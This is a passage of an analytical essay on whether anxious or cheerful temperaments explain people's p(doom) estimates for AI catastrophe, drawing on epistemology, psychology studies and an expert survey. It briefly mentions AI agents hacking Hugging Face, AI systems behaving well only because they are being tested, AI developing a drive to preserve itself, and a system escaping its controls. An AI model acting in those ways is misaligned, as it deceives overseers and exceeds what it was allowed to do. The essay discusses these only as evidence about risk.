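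Estimates of p(doom) may be a partial exception, because Ana's arguments do not fully support her figure of 30 per cent. If asked why she says 30 and not 10, she may only be able to say that 10 feels too low. She is then using a feeling about AI as evidence about AI. If her temperament explains that feeling well, this part of her estimate loses support, although her arguments are no weaker.

### The guidebook to Namibia

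Some philosophers think Relevance is roughly right but needs repair. In *An Explanationist Account of Genealogical Defeat*, Korman and Locke (2021) describe a woman, Nysha, who reads in a book that monarch butterflies live in Namibia. She then learns that the author has never been there, read anything about the country or spoken to anyone who has visited it, and made things up to get a book published. She should stop believing in the butterflies until she finds another source. Korman and Locke, who call their approach explanationism, think her belief is no longer justified because she ought to see that there is no suitable explanatory connection between her beliefs about Namibia and the facts.

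It is hard to say what connection would be suitable, since our belief that the sun will rise tomorrow has to pass the test. One suggestion is that facts from the same domain must help to explain the belief. Past sunrises help to explain why we expect another, while no facts about Namibia explain what is in the book. But a fact belongs to many domains. Ana's belief is about AI, but also about technology, the future and dangers, and the verdict may depend on which of these the critic picks. A second suggestion is that something must explain both the belief and the fact. The earth's rotation explains the past sunrises that led us to expect another, and it will also explain tomorrow's.

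Korman and Locke prefer an approach based on support. As *Debunking Debunking* (Bourget and Mendelovici 2023) restates it, your belief is undermined if you learn that nothing you treat as a reason for it both helps to explain it and actually supports it. Korman and Locke need the words "treat as a reason" because of a case about a light switch. Sonya is in a bright room and sees a switch labelled "lights" in the "on" position, so she believes that the lights are on. She then learns that the switch controls a different room. The lights might still help to explain her belief, since she might not have seen the switch without them, but she never treated this as a reason for it.

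Suppose news of rapid progress in AI makes Ana anxious, and in this state she comes to believe a catastrophe is coming because of a rumour about a laboratory. If the rumour is baseless, her belief has the same problem as Sonya's. The progress helped cause her belief and may be a good reason for concern, but she based the belief on the rumour. If she had based it on the progress instead, it would pass the test. The test can apply to forecasts because it does not require the catastrophe to have caused anything.

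Bourget and Mendelovici argue that even this version counts too many beliefs as defeated. In their main example, a random cosmic event causes a young girl, Gabby, to believe that ripe Gala apples are red before she has seen or heard of one. The event also fixes the belief so firmly that no experience could strengthen or weaken it. As an adult, Gabby sees many red Gala apples. She later learns that the cosmic event caused her belief and that the apples had no influence on it. Since nothing that explains the belief supports it, an explanationist should say that it is defeated. But Gabby has seen the apples, and Bourget and Mendelovici conclude that her belief is in good standing.

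Their own test applies to each justification separately. A justification loses its force when you learn that it would be at least as likely to be true if your belief were false. For example, Carlos believes that Bob is a good student because Bob got an A in Alice's class, and then learns that Alice gives everyone an A. Bob would have got the A even if he were a bad student, so the grade is no longer evidence that he is a good one. If Carlos has also read one of Bob's essays and found it excellent, the essay is still a reason for his belief.

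This is close to the likelihood ratio that a listener applies to Ana's testimony, except that Ana applies it to each of her own grounds. Bourget and Mendelovici think the origin of a belief matters only when you can learn something from it about how your evidence relates to the truth.

### Reliability and its rivals

A simpler proposal is that learning the cause of a belief should lower your confidence when that cause is a defective way of forming beliefs. Egeland accepts this but says it is too vague to be much use, because the disputes are all about what counts as defective. The philosopher Alvin Goldman gives examples including wishful thinking, reliance on emotional attachment, mere hunch and hasty generalisation, which he thinks are bad because they are unreliable. Stewart Cohen, another philosopher, thinks they are bad because they lead to beliefs that the evidence doesn't support.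 The difference could matter for Ana, because if her hunches about danger had a long record of being right, she could defend them as reliable without being able to point to any evidence behind them, but her hunches about human extinction have no such record.

Two attempts to be more exact use conditions that philosophers call sensitivity and safety. A belief is insensitive if you would still hold it even if it were false. An insensitive belief can still be justified, as White shows with the example of a jury that has fingerprints, eyewitness reports and a DNA match. The jurors are justified in believing that the defendant is guilty and that there was no conspiracy to frame him, even though they would still believe both if an elaborate conspiracy had planted all the evidence. Ana may likewise have good evidence even if she would have been fooled in some imaginable cases where AI is harmless.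 The more useful test for her is whether she would have given a lower figure if the evidence available to her had been more reassuring.

A belief is unsafe if you could easily have been wrong. Egeland describes a mother who plans to tell her daughter that storks bring babies but, to her own surprise, tells her the truth. The girl could easily have formed a false belief, but it seems odd to deny that she is justified. Korman and Locke describe the opposite case. Fred believes that mathematicians have proved Fermat's Last Theorem, then learns that his informants were descendants of Fermat who knew nothing about a proof and were promoting the family name. He should drop his belief in the theorem. Yet he could not easily have been wrong about it, because a true theorem can't be false and the family always deceives its chosen targets.

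Egeland concludes from these failures that no special principle of debunking exists, and offers a general form for such arguments instead. The critic first identifies the reason for which someone actually holds a belief, which Egeland calls the motivating reason. The critic then has to show one of three things:

- The motivating reason is not a good reason at all, as when it consists of wishful thinking, bias or the effects of brain damage. Freud's claim that people believe in God because they wish there were one is of this kind.
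- It is a good reason, but the person has other information that defeats it.
- It is a good reason, but the person's belief is not properly based on it. Whether this can happen depends on one's theory of what it takes to base a belief on a reason.

If the critic succeeds, the belief is unjustified as the person now holds it. The handout on White has an example that distinguishes the first kind of failure from the second. Smith publicly vowed to murder Jones, so you believe he did it. Your belief is reasonable until you hear that Smith was in another city that day. If you learn instead that you have been in a coma for two years, and that the coma produced your beliefs about both men, you never had a good reason for your belief. Ana may have begun with good arguments that she now has to doubt, or she may have already been convinced and never based her belief on the arguments.

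Egeland seems to disagree with Bourget and Mendelovici about Gabby. On his scheme, she holds her belief because of a cosmic event, which is not a reason, so her belief is unjustified. But he distinguishes holding a belief justifiably from having justification to hold it, which doesn't depend on one's actual motive. Gabby has seen the apples, so she has justification to believe that they are red. If Ana is asking what she ought to believe now, she needs the second notion, which depends on all her evidence.

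### What Ana would have to find out

The conditions that survive these counterexamples depend on facts about Ana that her critics seldom have, such as whether her anxiety still sustains the belief or only prompted her to look into the subject. She could test this, much as White's experimenters poke the coin, by writing down her estimate and her reasons at intervals as her mood changes. If her estimate falls to 15 per cent during a restful fortnight and returns to 30 after a week of bad sleep, with no news about AI in between, her mood is affecting her judgement. She could also check whether steps that looked obvious in one entry look doubtful in another. A steady estimate would be less informative, because a lifelong disposition might raise it by the same amount every time.

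Another question is whether contrary evidence would have moved her. Ideally, she would have lowered her estimate of the danger after good research results by about as much as she raised it after equally strong bad news. It would count against her if she treated every reassuring result as a sign that the danger was better hidden than she had thought. A few reassuring results might have that explanation, since an AI system could behave well because it is being tested. But if she can always find such an explanation, no result could lower her estimate.

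The third is whether she has support for her belief that doesn't depend on her anxiety. Bourget and Mendelovici give an example in which a bad cause and a good reason lead to the same belief. Ken wakes up at a party unsure whether he is in Los Angeles or Barbie Land. He dimly sees someone in a judge's robe and, because he is sexist, concludes that it is a man. Then he hears someone address the person as "Judge Ken", which he knows is the name of the only male judge in Barbie Land. He also learns from this that he is in Barbie Land, where nearly all the judges are women, so the robe was no sign of a man. He has lost his original justification, but his belief is now better supported than before.

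Ana's equivalent of the name would be evidence that people of any temperament can check. Singal recounts how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. This is evidence that AI systems can do things their makers neither intended nor noticed, though it doesn't settle whether they could cause human extinction. Anxiety could still affect how much weight Ana gives such an incident. She can limit this by asking calm people who know the subject how much the incident changed their estimates, provided they didn't become her friends by agreeing with her.

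### Whether debunking proves too much

Ana might answer that fear exists to detect danger, so having come to her belief through a fearful disposition counts in its favour. Sinclair discusses a comparison that gives this reply some support. Our ability to locate boulders plausibly evolved in part because it helped our ancestors keep track of them, so an evolutionary explanation of that ability does nothing to discredit it. Joyce thinks our ability to make moral judgements evolved instead because it made people cooperate, and that this explanation does discredit it.

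Fear looks more like the ability to judge boulders, since it presumably helped our ancestors notice predators and avoid cliffs. But this is weak support for a figure of 30 per cent. A fear of predators can be useful even if it is usually mistaken, because fleeing from nothing is much less harmful than being eaten. And an ability that helped people deal with predators may not help them forecast technology. Ana can reasonably take her fear as a reason to investigate AI, but it is weak evidence about what she should conclude.

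She might also argue that AI is in fact dangerous, that her fear is a response to this danger, and that her fear is therefore trustworthy. This seems to assume what is in dispute. Korman and Locke consider a believer in a Creator of All Things who learns that her belief is a by-product of evolution. The believer replies that the Creator is responsible for evolution too. Korman and Locke see nothing wrong with reasoning like this, because forbidding her to rely on her belief at this stage would assume that she had already lost her right to it.

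Letting people assume that a belief is true while they examine its cause may seem too generous, but it doesn't save every belief. Suppose we let Ana assume that AI is dangerous. If she has been anxious since childhood and would have feared AI just as much had it been harmless, her fear still has no connection to the danger. If she became afraid only after seeing particular experiments, her fear may well be connected to it.

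A more sweeping reply is that debunking arguments undermine too much, including themselves. Egeland reports that the philosopher Amia Srinivasan has argued that they are invariably self-defeating. Some of the rules already discussed are open to this charge. A person who thinks that beliefs are worthless if a different education would have changed them probably owes that opinion to an education, and would have to abandon it. White makes the related point that if evolution cast doubt on our everyday and scientific beliefs, we would also have to doubt the theory of evolution. A critic who explains every p(doom) by temperament has the same problem, as Lewis's dilemma for the Freudians showed.

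This is a good objection to sweeping rules, but it doesn't answer a specific charge against Ana. Carlos can accept that Bob's A is worthless as evidence without doubting his ability to reason, and you can distrust your belief about Waterloo without distrusting your belief that you took a pill. If Ana finds that her estimate rises and falls with her sleep, she can take this seriously without a theory that all human judgement is corrupt. She only needs to trust her records, and her anxiety is no particular reason to think she has misread them.

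A critic can also argue for a more modest conclusion. *That is just what they want you to believe* (2018) defends an argument from the premise "that's just what the economic elite want you to believe" to the conclusion "you should lower your confidence in your belief", which doesn't require giving the belief up. The argument applies to beliefs held on someone else's word. According to the paper, if the elite want you to hold such a belief, that is evidence that the belief isn't safe and so isn't knowledge. Egeland, who denies that knowledge requires safety, would reply with the case of the girl whose mother nearly told her about storks. But a smaller loss of confidence can be reasonable even if he is right. If the girl learned what her mother had planned to say, she could reasonably become a little less sure of her mother's other answers about babies while still believing most of them.

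The modest conclusion suits Ana better than an all-or-nothing one because she already expresses her belief as a number. Bourget and Mendelovici also think that justification comes in degrees, and that learning how weak a piece of evidence is should reduce justification by degrees. Suppose, with invented figures, that Ana would have put the odds of catastrophe at 1 to 28, or about 3 per cent, before she knew anything about AI. The arguments she has studied multiply these odds by 4, which brings her to 12.5 per cent. Her sense that something is badly wrong multiplies them by another 3, which brings her to 30 per cent.

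If she discovers that she would have had this sense of alarm whether or not AI was dangerous, she should go back to 12.5 per cent. If she finds that people like her are one and a half times as likely to have it when the danger is real as when it isn't, she should settle on about 18 per cent. If her alarm is not evidence of danger, and her anxiety has also made the arguments look twice as strong as they are, she should drop to about 7 per cent. That is still higher than the 3 per cent she started with, because some of the support for her belief did not come from her anxiety.

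## Whether temperament drives the estimates and makes them worse

To debunk Ana's 30 per cent estimate, a critic must show that her anxiety raised it and that this moved it further from what the evidence supports. Showing that she is anxious doesn't establish either. Psychologists have evidence on both points, but very little of it is about p(doom), and most of it comes from people who do not work on AI.

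### Personality and attitudes to AI

Neuroticism, a lasting tendency to feel worried, sad or easily upset, is the standard measure closest to an anxious temperament. Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano included it in *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, the study that comes nearest to testing whether anxious people expect an AI catastrophe. They recruited 402 US residents online in June 2023 and had half of them talk to a chatbot before taking the survey, as Hedrih (2026) reports in *Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*. Participants rated their agreement with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world", and most disagreed with the gloomiest ones. The more neurotic and lonelier participants viewed AI's large-scale impact less favourably, while agreeable people, sociable people and people familiar with technology viewed it more favourably. Hedrih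 gives the direction of these differences but not their size.

Despite the title, participants responding to these statements do not estimate a probability. Someone who considers a takeover 2 per cent likely can worry about it more than someone who considers it 30 per cent likely. Asking neurotic people whether they worry is also somewhat circular, because they worry more about most things. A neurotic participant might agree that she worries about an AI takeover, a terrorist attack and defaulting on her mortgage without thinking any of them more probable than her neighbour does.

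Other researchers have studied attitudes to AI in general, which resemble p(doom) even less, since people can dislike AI for threatening their jobs or privacy. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) cites a 2022 study by Sindermann and colleagues that linked fear of AI to neuroticism in both Chinese and German participants. But in *Attitudes towards AI*, Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024) thought it was still unclear whether personality affects these attitudes, partly because researchers had measured the attitudes in so many improvised ways.

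*Medical students' attitudes toward artificial intelligence and their personality traits* reports correlations for 253 students in China, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relation. Neuroticism had a correlation of only −0.04 with positive attitudes to AI, and −0.26 with scores for negative attitudes. The second figure would mean that more neurotic students were less negative about AI, unless the negative items were scored in reverse, as they often are, so that a high score means fewer objections. Reverse scoring would explain why open and agreeable students, who had more positive attitudes, also scored higher on the negative scale. If so, more neurotic students were more negative about AI, but neuroticism accounted for only about 7 per cent of the variation in scores on that scale (0.26 squared).

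In *Personality, usage, and perceptions of AI in medical education*, another study of Chinese medical students, the more neurotic students were slightly more concerned about data privacy and security. That is a sensible concern for a future doctor, and it has little to do with human extinction.

Lay people's fears may also come from their beliefs about the world rather than their temperament. PsyPost's *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* describes research in which people rated global threats as more severe if they felt that the end of the world was approaching or thought that humans would cause it. A cheerful person can hold either belief, and some religious participants even viewed the end favourably, as a necessary step towards something better.

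### The survey of AI experts

Nobody appears to have published a study that measures both temperament and p(doom) in AI experts. So anyone who attributes Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent to an anxious temperament, or Scott Aaronson's 2 per cent to a cheerful one, is guessing.

The closest evidence comes from a survey that tests a different explanation. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked people with experience of machine learning how well they knew various technical concepts and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. They did not give a p(doom). Forty-three per cent agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, although 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers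 should be concerned about them.

Field found that the answers formed two clusters. Some experts saw AI as a tool that people can control, and tended to believe that we can always turn off a misbehaving system. Others saw future AI as an agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. The first group knew less about AI safety research. One of the concepts in the survey was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would have reasons to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. People who knew this concept better tended to agree less that the risks are overstated (correlation −0.23). Another concept was scalable oversight, or ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of the people who knew it well or fairly well, 15 per cent agreed that we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the others.

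Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with this research than from disagreement with it. If he is right, many experts with a low p(doom) have not encountered the arguments, and temperament may have little to do with their estimates. Familiarity is also a more respectable cause of belief than anxiety, because people who know an argument may believe its conclusion because the argument is good. But people who know what a natal chart is are probably more likely than others to believe in astrology, which is not evidence that astrology is true.

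The correlations don't show that familiarity causes concern, because people who already think AI might kill everyone have more reason to read about how it could happen than people who think the idea is silly. Safety researchers, who made up only about 9 per cent of the sample and mostly came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey, were both unusually familiar with the concepts and unusually worried. On a scale where 5 means strong agreement that the risks are overstated, they averaged 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. A few such people could produce much of a correlation as small as −0.23. Field acknowledges that experts interested in safety may also have been more willing to answer.

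In the same survey, the most concerned participants were slightly less familiar with the concepts of ordinary machine learning. A sceptic could argue that pessimists may be alarmed because they don't know how the technology works, but this correlation is no better evidence of a cause than the other one.

Field also ran a small experiment, which could in principle show causation. He randomly assigned participants to read one of four passages. Three were warnings: one by Stuart Russell about AI, one by the computer scientist Bill Joy mostly about other technologies, and a vivid scenario of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article that did not mention extinction. Concern rose slightly afterward, but too little for Field to conclude that the passages had any effect. Reading one short passage is a weak test of what years of reading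 would do, and only 87 people continued past it to the last part of the survey.

The survey also doesn't rule out that temperament drives the estimates, because anxiety may have led some of the experts to read about AI safety.

### When the belief comes first

Even if a future survey found that experts with a high p(doom) are more anxious than their colleagues, it would not show that anxiety had raised their estimates. A calm person who comes to believe there is a 30 per cent chance of everyone she knows dying is unlikely to stay calm. Questionnaires about temperament ask how people usually feel, but someone who has been frightened for two years may well answer that she is usually frightened. The survey would then record a correlation between anxiety and p(doom) even if temperament had influenced nobody's estimate.

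Research on depression suggests that expectations and mood can each affect the other. *The Relationships between Prospection, Self-Efficacy, and Depression in College Students* reviews studies in which hopelessness about the future predicted depressive symptoms five weeks later in undergraduates, and two to four years later in adolescents at high risk. In another study, depression predicted a negative view of one's own projects two years later. Some psychologists conclude that gloomy expectations and depression sustain each other.

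The critic therefore needs a measure of temperament from before the person had heard the case for AI catastrophe. A long-running study that tested its members for neuroticism as students in 2005 could ask them for a p(doom) now. If the more anxious students gave higher figures, fear of AI could not be the reason they were anxious then. Something else, such as an upbringing that made people anxious and suspicious of technology, might still explain both, so an experiment would be better. Researchers could offer an effective treatment for anxiety to a randomly chosen half of a group and see whether that half lowered its estimates. For someone like Ana, the best evidence available may be whether her family remembers her already being a worrier at ten.

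### How much temperament could explain

Even if anxiety does raise estimates, the effect could be too small to explain the disagreement about AI. To illustrate with two invented values, suppose the correlation between anxiety and p(doom) is 0.3, slightly stronger than the one among the Chinese medical students, and that anxiety causes all of it. Suppose also that people's estimates have a standard deviation (the usual measure of how far people differ from the average) of 2 units of log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. If the average estimate were 10 per cent, about two-thirds of people would then fall between 1.5 and 45 per cent.

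Someone one standard deviation more anxious than average, and so more anxious than about five people in six, would be higher by

0.3 × 2 = 0.6 units of log-odds

which multiplies the odds by about 1.8. An estimate of 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9, becomes about 17 per cent. The same rule gives the difference in anxiety needed to account for larger gaps.

| Gap between two estimates | Difference in anxiety needed to explain it |
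|---|---|
| 10% and 17% | 1 standard deviation |
| 0.38% and 3%, the median superforecaster and AI expert in the forecasting tournament | 3.5 |
| 1% and 30%, Ben and Ana | 6.2 |
| 1% and 50% | 7.7 |

Two people would be about 7.7 standard deviations apart in anxiety if one were the most anxious person in a town of 15,000 and the other the calmest. Differences in anxiety also have trouble explaining the gap between the experts and the superforecasters, because the table compares the two groups' medians. If superforecasters differed from one another as much as people in general do, the typical AI expert would have to be more anxious than all but about one in 4,000 superforecasters.

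The effect is still large enough to matter in individual cases. If Ana is two standard deviations more anxious than average and Ben is two less, temperament multiplies the odds she gives by 11 relative to his. That would raise an estimate from 1 per cent to 10 per cent. The remaining gap, from 10 to 30 per cent, would need another explanation, such as what each of them has read.

A critic could fairly reply that short questionnaires are crude. The Ten Item Personality Inventory, which Guingrich and Graziano used, covers five traits with two questions each. If half the variation in people's scores were noise, a measured correlation of 0.3 would correspond to about 0.42 with anxiety itself. Moving an estimate from 1 to 50 per cent would still take a difference of more than five standard deviations in anxiety. The correlation of 0.3 may also overstate anxiety's effect, since anxiety may not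 cause all of it. A critic who knew the real effect could remove it from Ana's estimate and keep the rest.

### Depressive realism

If temperament influences estimates, the critic still has to show that it makes them worse. Some psychologists have argued that gloomy people see the world more accurately than cheerful ones, an idea known as depressive realism. Asia Research News' *A depressive mood may encourage sound judgment* describes the classic kind of experiment, in which participants choose whether to press a button and then see whether a green light comes on. A computer switches the light at random. Healthy participants tended to think they had a good deal of control over the light, while those in a depressive mood realised that they had none.

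The pooled evidence is much less striking. Moore and Fresco's *Depressive realism* (2012) combined 75 studies with 7,305 participants and found that depressed people were more realistic by 0.07 standard deviations. If you picked one depressed and one non-depressed person at random, the depressed one would be more realistic about 52 times in 100. Both groups were too positive on average, by 0.14 for depressed people and 0.29 for the others. The depressed group's advantage was 0.15 in studies that had no objective standard to compare judgements with, but only 0.03 in studies that had one, which casts doubt on the claim that depressed people judge more accurately.

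Ten years later, Dev, Moore and colleagues (*Sadder ≠ Wiser*, 2022) tested the theory again with 246 paid online workers and 134 students. They registered their plan in advance, which stops researchers from picking whichever analysis gives the result they want. They found no sign that people with more depressive symptoms judged their control or performance more realistically.

The largest review, *Depression and accuracy of judgment* (Yeung, Lam and Chan, 2026), combined 151 samples totalling 33,043 participants and found that depressive mood went with slightly less accurate judgement, by 0.09 standard deviations. Depressed people were more likely to do well when judging how much control they had, and on tasks that were analytically complex or about themselves. They were more likely to do badly on simple tasks, tasks that weren't about themselves and tasks involving ambiguous social information,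 and when their depression was severe.

It is hard to say which of these results applies to p(doom). Estimating the risk from AI is analytically complex, which would suggest that gloomy people do it better, but the estimate isn't a judgement about oneself, which would suggest the opposite. The effects are also too small for Ana or Ben to claim much from them. And the studies concern depression, which often accompanies anxiety but is a different condition, so a lifelong worrier may not be depressed.

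### Forecasts that people could check

*Depression is linked to a genuine pessimistic bias* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which Joseph Maffly-Kipp and colleagues recruited 372 adults who had either many depressive symptoms or very few. Participants gave the percentage chance that each of 40 ordinary events would happen to them in the next month. Half the events were pleasant, such as a leisure trip, and half were unpleasant, such as a headache. After one month and again after two, the researchers asked which events had occurred and collected new forecasts.

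Participants with many symptoms underestimated the likelihood of pleasant events, and those with few symptoms overestimated it. For unpleasant events, which are closer to what p(doom) measures, people with more symptoms were less accurate, but they did not consistently guess too high or too low. However, earlier research on monthly forecasts found that people with many depressive symptoms expected more bad events than they went on to experience, and that healthy people expected fewer.

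The two groups also revised their forecasts differently. When something pleasant happened, depressed participants readily raised their expectations for the next month but often lowered them again by the month after. Their revisions to forecasts about unpleasant events tended to last. Someone who treated news about AI this way might raise her p(doom) after an alarming incident and keep it there, but lower it for only a few weeks after a reassuring result.

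In *Is depression associated with reduced optimistic belief updating?*, participants estimated the chance of bad things happening to them and then received new information. Healthy participants changed their estimates more when the news was good than when it was bad, while participants with depression responded about equally to both. Other researchers have criticised the evidence for this optimistic pattern, and its defenders have replied. If the pattern is real, a cheerful person like Ben may react too little to evidence that AI is dangerous.

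Gloomy expectations can also be accurate if gloomy people have worse prospects. *Biased belief priors versus biased belief updating* tested this by asking people whether others would choose them as a teammate and then counting how often others did. Participants with higher depression scores started with lower expectations, but differences in how often others chose them did not explain this. Starting beliefs and actual popularity were almost uncorrelated (0.06) across the 66 people in that analysis, so the confident participants did not judge their popularity well either.

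All these studies asked people about their own prospects, and the monthly forecasts covered only everyday events. A bias in predicting headaches and holidays may not extend to predicting the future of a technology. A closer test would ask anxious and calm people how likely certain events in AI are within the next year, such as a new system passing a particular test or a company reporting that one of its systems had escaped its controls. Researchers could then check whether the anxious forecasters overestimated the likelihood of the bad outcomes. This would give some evidence about their judgement of AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor would point out that skill at such questions may not carry over to forecasting extinction.

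Even knowing the exact size of Ana's bias, the critic could not tell whether it had made her estimate worse. Suppose again that without her anxiety she would have said 15 per cent instead of 30. If a fair reading of the evidence supports 10 per cent, anxiety has moved her further from that figure, but if it supports 25 per cent, anxiety has moved her closer, perhaps by offsetting some wishful thinking or making up for evidence she had missed. To find out which, the critic has to estimate the danger from what is known about AI.

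## The same explanations turned on optimists

Ben's estimate of 1 per cent has psychological explanations too. People with a high p(doom) say that people with a low one are hopeful, complacent or in denial, and some former optimists say they used to be like this. *Psychology of AI doomers and AI optimists*, by Joep Meindertsma and Igor Ivanov, discusses both sides. Meindertsma founded the campaign group PauseAI, and Ivanov is a psychotherapist who helps people working on AI safety. Most people who offer such explanations apply them only to the other side, which can badly distort what a listener concludes from two conflicting estimates.

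### Why someone might say 1 per cent

The simplest explanation of optimism is wishful thinking. People tend to be too optimistic about their own futures, according to Pronin (2006), a review of research on bias, and hardly anyone wants AI to kill them. But Ana doesn't want that either. If wishful thinking lowers everyone's estimate of the risk equally, it can't explain why Ben's is so much lower than hers, and it implies that her 30 per cent is too low as well. Ben's critic has to show that wishful thinking lowers his estimate more than hers.

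Another explanation is that optimists assume tomorrow will resemble today. Someone who lives beside a river and predicts every morning that it won't flood will be right almost every day, but will have no warning when it does. Still, the assumption is often sensible, and it doesn't always lead to a low estimate of the risk. A person who expects AI to keep improving as fast as it has lately is also projecting the recent past forward, and may find the result alarming. To show whether the optimist or the alarmed person is mistaken, a critic has to say what is likely to continue, which is a question about AI rather than about anyone's psychology.

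People who have spent decades building AI have a reason not to conclude that it could destroy humanity, just as people who have spent decades warning about it have a reason not to conclude that the danger was imaginary. In Field's survey of AI experts, people in industry were the most inclined to say that the risks are overstated, and safety researchers were the least. This could be because people protect their life's work, but also because they choose work that suits what they already believe. The forecasting tournament fits the idea that people protect their life's work less well, because the median AI expert gave a probability of extinction about eight times as high as the median superforecaster's, and superforecasters have no career in AI to defend. The comparison would mean little if most of those experts made their careers studying the danger.

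A cheerful temperament is the closest counterpart to Ana's anxiety, and the evidence for its influence is just as weak. Agreeable and sociable people viewed AI's impact more favourably in Guingrich and Graziano's survey, but respondents didn't give probabilities.

### Bengio on his former view

Critics usually have to guess what an optimist feels, but Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known AI researchers, described his own feelings in a 2023 essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He began his research in 1986 and for most of his career treated AI as a purely scientific problem. Then he read a draft of *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's 2019 book, which argues that losing control of superhuman AI could endanger humanity. He says he understood the argument intellectually but had not digested what it meant for him and his career. He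 kept feeling good about his work, "somehow looking the other way" when it came to catastrophe.

He had reasons as well as feelings. He thought that human-level AI was decades to centuries away, that the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to threaten anyone, and that society would benefit enormously before any danger arrived. He also thought it would be hard to design safety mechanisms for systems that didn't exist yet. When ChatGPT came out in late 2022, he immediately looked for failures and found some, but within a month or two it had impressed him. GPT-4 then showed further progress in reasoning. He changed his forecast for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 per cent confidence, and signed an open letter calling for more caution.

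Bengio thinks such a change of mind is difficult because people want to see themselves as good and their work as useful. The thought that they may have contributed to something terrible is painful, so they brush it aside or find "comfort in reassuring arguments". In *Yoshua Bengio*, a TIME profile from the same year, he compares the experience to believing you have acted well all your life and then hearing that you have been building a bomb.

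His feelings explain only part of his former view. He had expected human-level AI to be far off, and ChatGPT gave him a good reason to change that forecast whatever he felt about his career. His feelings more plausibly explain why he put Russell's argument aside as a matter for the distant future, even though he found it worthy of attention. One of his reasons, that nobody could yet design safety mechanisms for future AI, also looks like the kind of reassuring argument he describes. It may be a reason to put off the work, but it is no reason to expect the AI to be safe.

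If Bengio is right about himself, his confidence in 2019 gave listeners less reason for reassurance than it seemed to. That doesn't make his present view correct, and he has strong feelings on that side too. He writes about his 20-month-old grandchild and his empathy for everyone whose life AI might destroy. He accepts that cognitive biases most likely still affect his thinking, and asks people on both sides to examine the emotions behind their certainty.

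Bengio says in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that he would "really like to be convinced that we need not worry", so wishful thinking, at least, is a poor explanation of his present view. His hope for a low estimate of the risk gives listeners no reason to discount his high one.

### Elmore on her former allies

Bengio's essay is about himself, but pessimists also give psychological explanations of other people's views. Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns for an international treaty to pause the development of the most advanced AI. In June 2026 she appeared on Liron Shapira's podcast *Doom Debates* to criticise people in the AI safety community, including several who had joined AI companies. In *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, Shapira says she "isn't afraid to psychoanalyze her subjects" and that he pushes back on this, although he belongs to her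 organisation.

Elmore, who put her p(doom) at 50 to 60 per cent, suggested that people in the community resist a pause partly because they want AI safety to remain a technical problem they can deal with in their own way. She thinks those with shares in Anthropic or OpenAI are also, at some level, hoping their company will win. She had called one researcher, Joe Carlsmith, a sellout for joining Anthropic. She said such people can give all kinds of reasons, but asked why they wouldn't stop AI development first.

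Elmore does argue for stopping AI development, on the grounds that people could restart it later if that proved safe. Someone at Anthropic might reply that a company that paused alone would only let its rivals take the lead. Elmore could dispute this, but whether the person owns shares in Anthropic has no bearing on how good the reply is.

Elmore's explanations are also more about what people do than about how likely they think a catastrophe is. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, gives a p(doom) of more than 10 per cent, so a low estimate can't be why he works there. A person can consider catastrophe quite likely and join an AI company in the hope of preventing it. In *Read “The moral critic of the AI industry”*, Elmore quotes the writer Mordechai Rorvig on how her criticism of Carlsmith affected his thinking. Rorvig changed his mind about Carlsmith's decision to move, not about the danger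 from AI.

People have used Anthropic employees' shares to explain opposite faults. After Hubinger's post, many said that staff were exaggerating the danger ahead of a share sale, whereas Elmore thinks the shares make them too willing to keep building. Both could be true of different people. But if owning shares is as likely to make someone overstate the danger as understate it, a listener who knows that a speaker owns them still can't tell which way to adjust the speaker's estimate.

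### Ana and Ben together

Turning a psychological explanation back on the critic is sometimes only a retort. A critic says that Ana is anxious, and she answers that he is in denial. Both may be right, but that doesn't change how dangerous AI is. A listener can make better use of the point by discounting both sides' opinions equally.

Let H again be the claim that the danger is high, with the listener starting out 20 per cent confident in it. Ana's high estimate has a likelihood ratio of 4 at face value and 1.5 once the listener knows she is anxious. We can invent figures for Ben that mirror hers. A speaker of unknown temperament gives a low estimate with probability 0.2 if H is true and 0.8 if it is false, a ratio of 0.25. A speaker as cheerful as Ben gives one with probability 0.6 if H is true and 0.9 if it is false, a ratio of about 0.67. On its own, Ben's estimate would lower the listener's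 confidence from 20 per cent to about 6 per cent at face value, but only to about 14 per cent once the listener knows he is cheerful.

If we assume the reports are independent given H, we can combine them by multiplying the two ratios. Independence here means that if you already knew whether H was true, hearing one estimate would not help you predict the other.

| How the listener treats the reports | Ana's ratio | Ben's ratio | Combined ratio | Confidence in H |
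|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes both at face value | 4 | 0.25 | 1 | 20% |
| Discounts both | 1.5 | 0.67 | 1 | 20% |
| Discounts only Ana | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 9% |
| Discounts only Ben | 4 | 0.67 | 2.67 | 40% |

If the listener treats Ana and Ben alike, their reports cancel out, and the listener is back at 20 per cent and has to rely on prior knowledge and the arguments about AI itself. If the listener discounts only one of them for temperament, the same two reports lead to either 9 or 40 per cent, depending on which one is discounted.

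The listener returns to exactly 20 per cent because Ben's values were chosen to mirror Ana's. Discounting everyone can also change the result when one side has more people. If three people like Ana and one like Ben gave independent estimates, the listener would reach 80 per cent by taking them all at face value, but 36 per cent after discounting all four.

Discounting only Ana can be reasonable. A listener who knows that she is anxious but knows nothing about Ben's temperament can use 0.25 for Ben, because that figure is an average over speakers of every temperament. But it would be a mistake to notice that Ben is cheerful and ignore it, or to look into Ana's temperament intending to use the result only if she turned out to be anxious.

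### When one side deserves a larger discount

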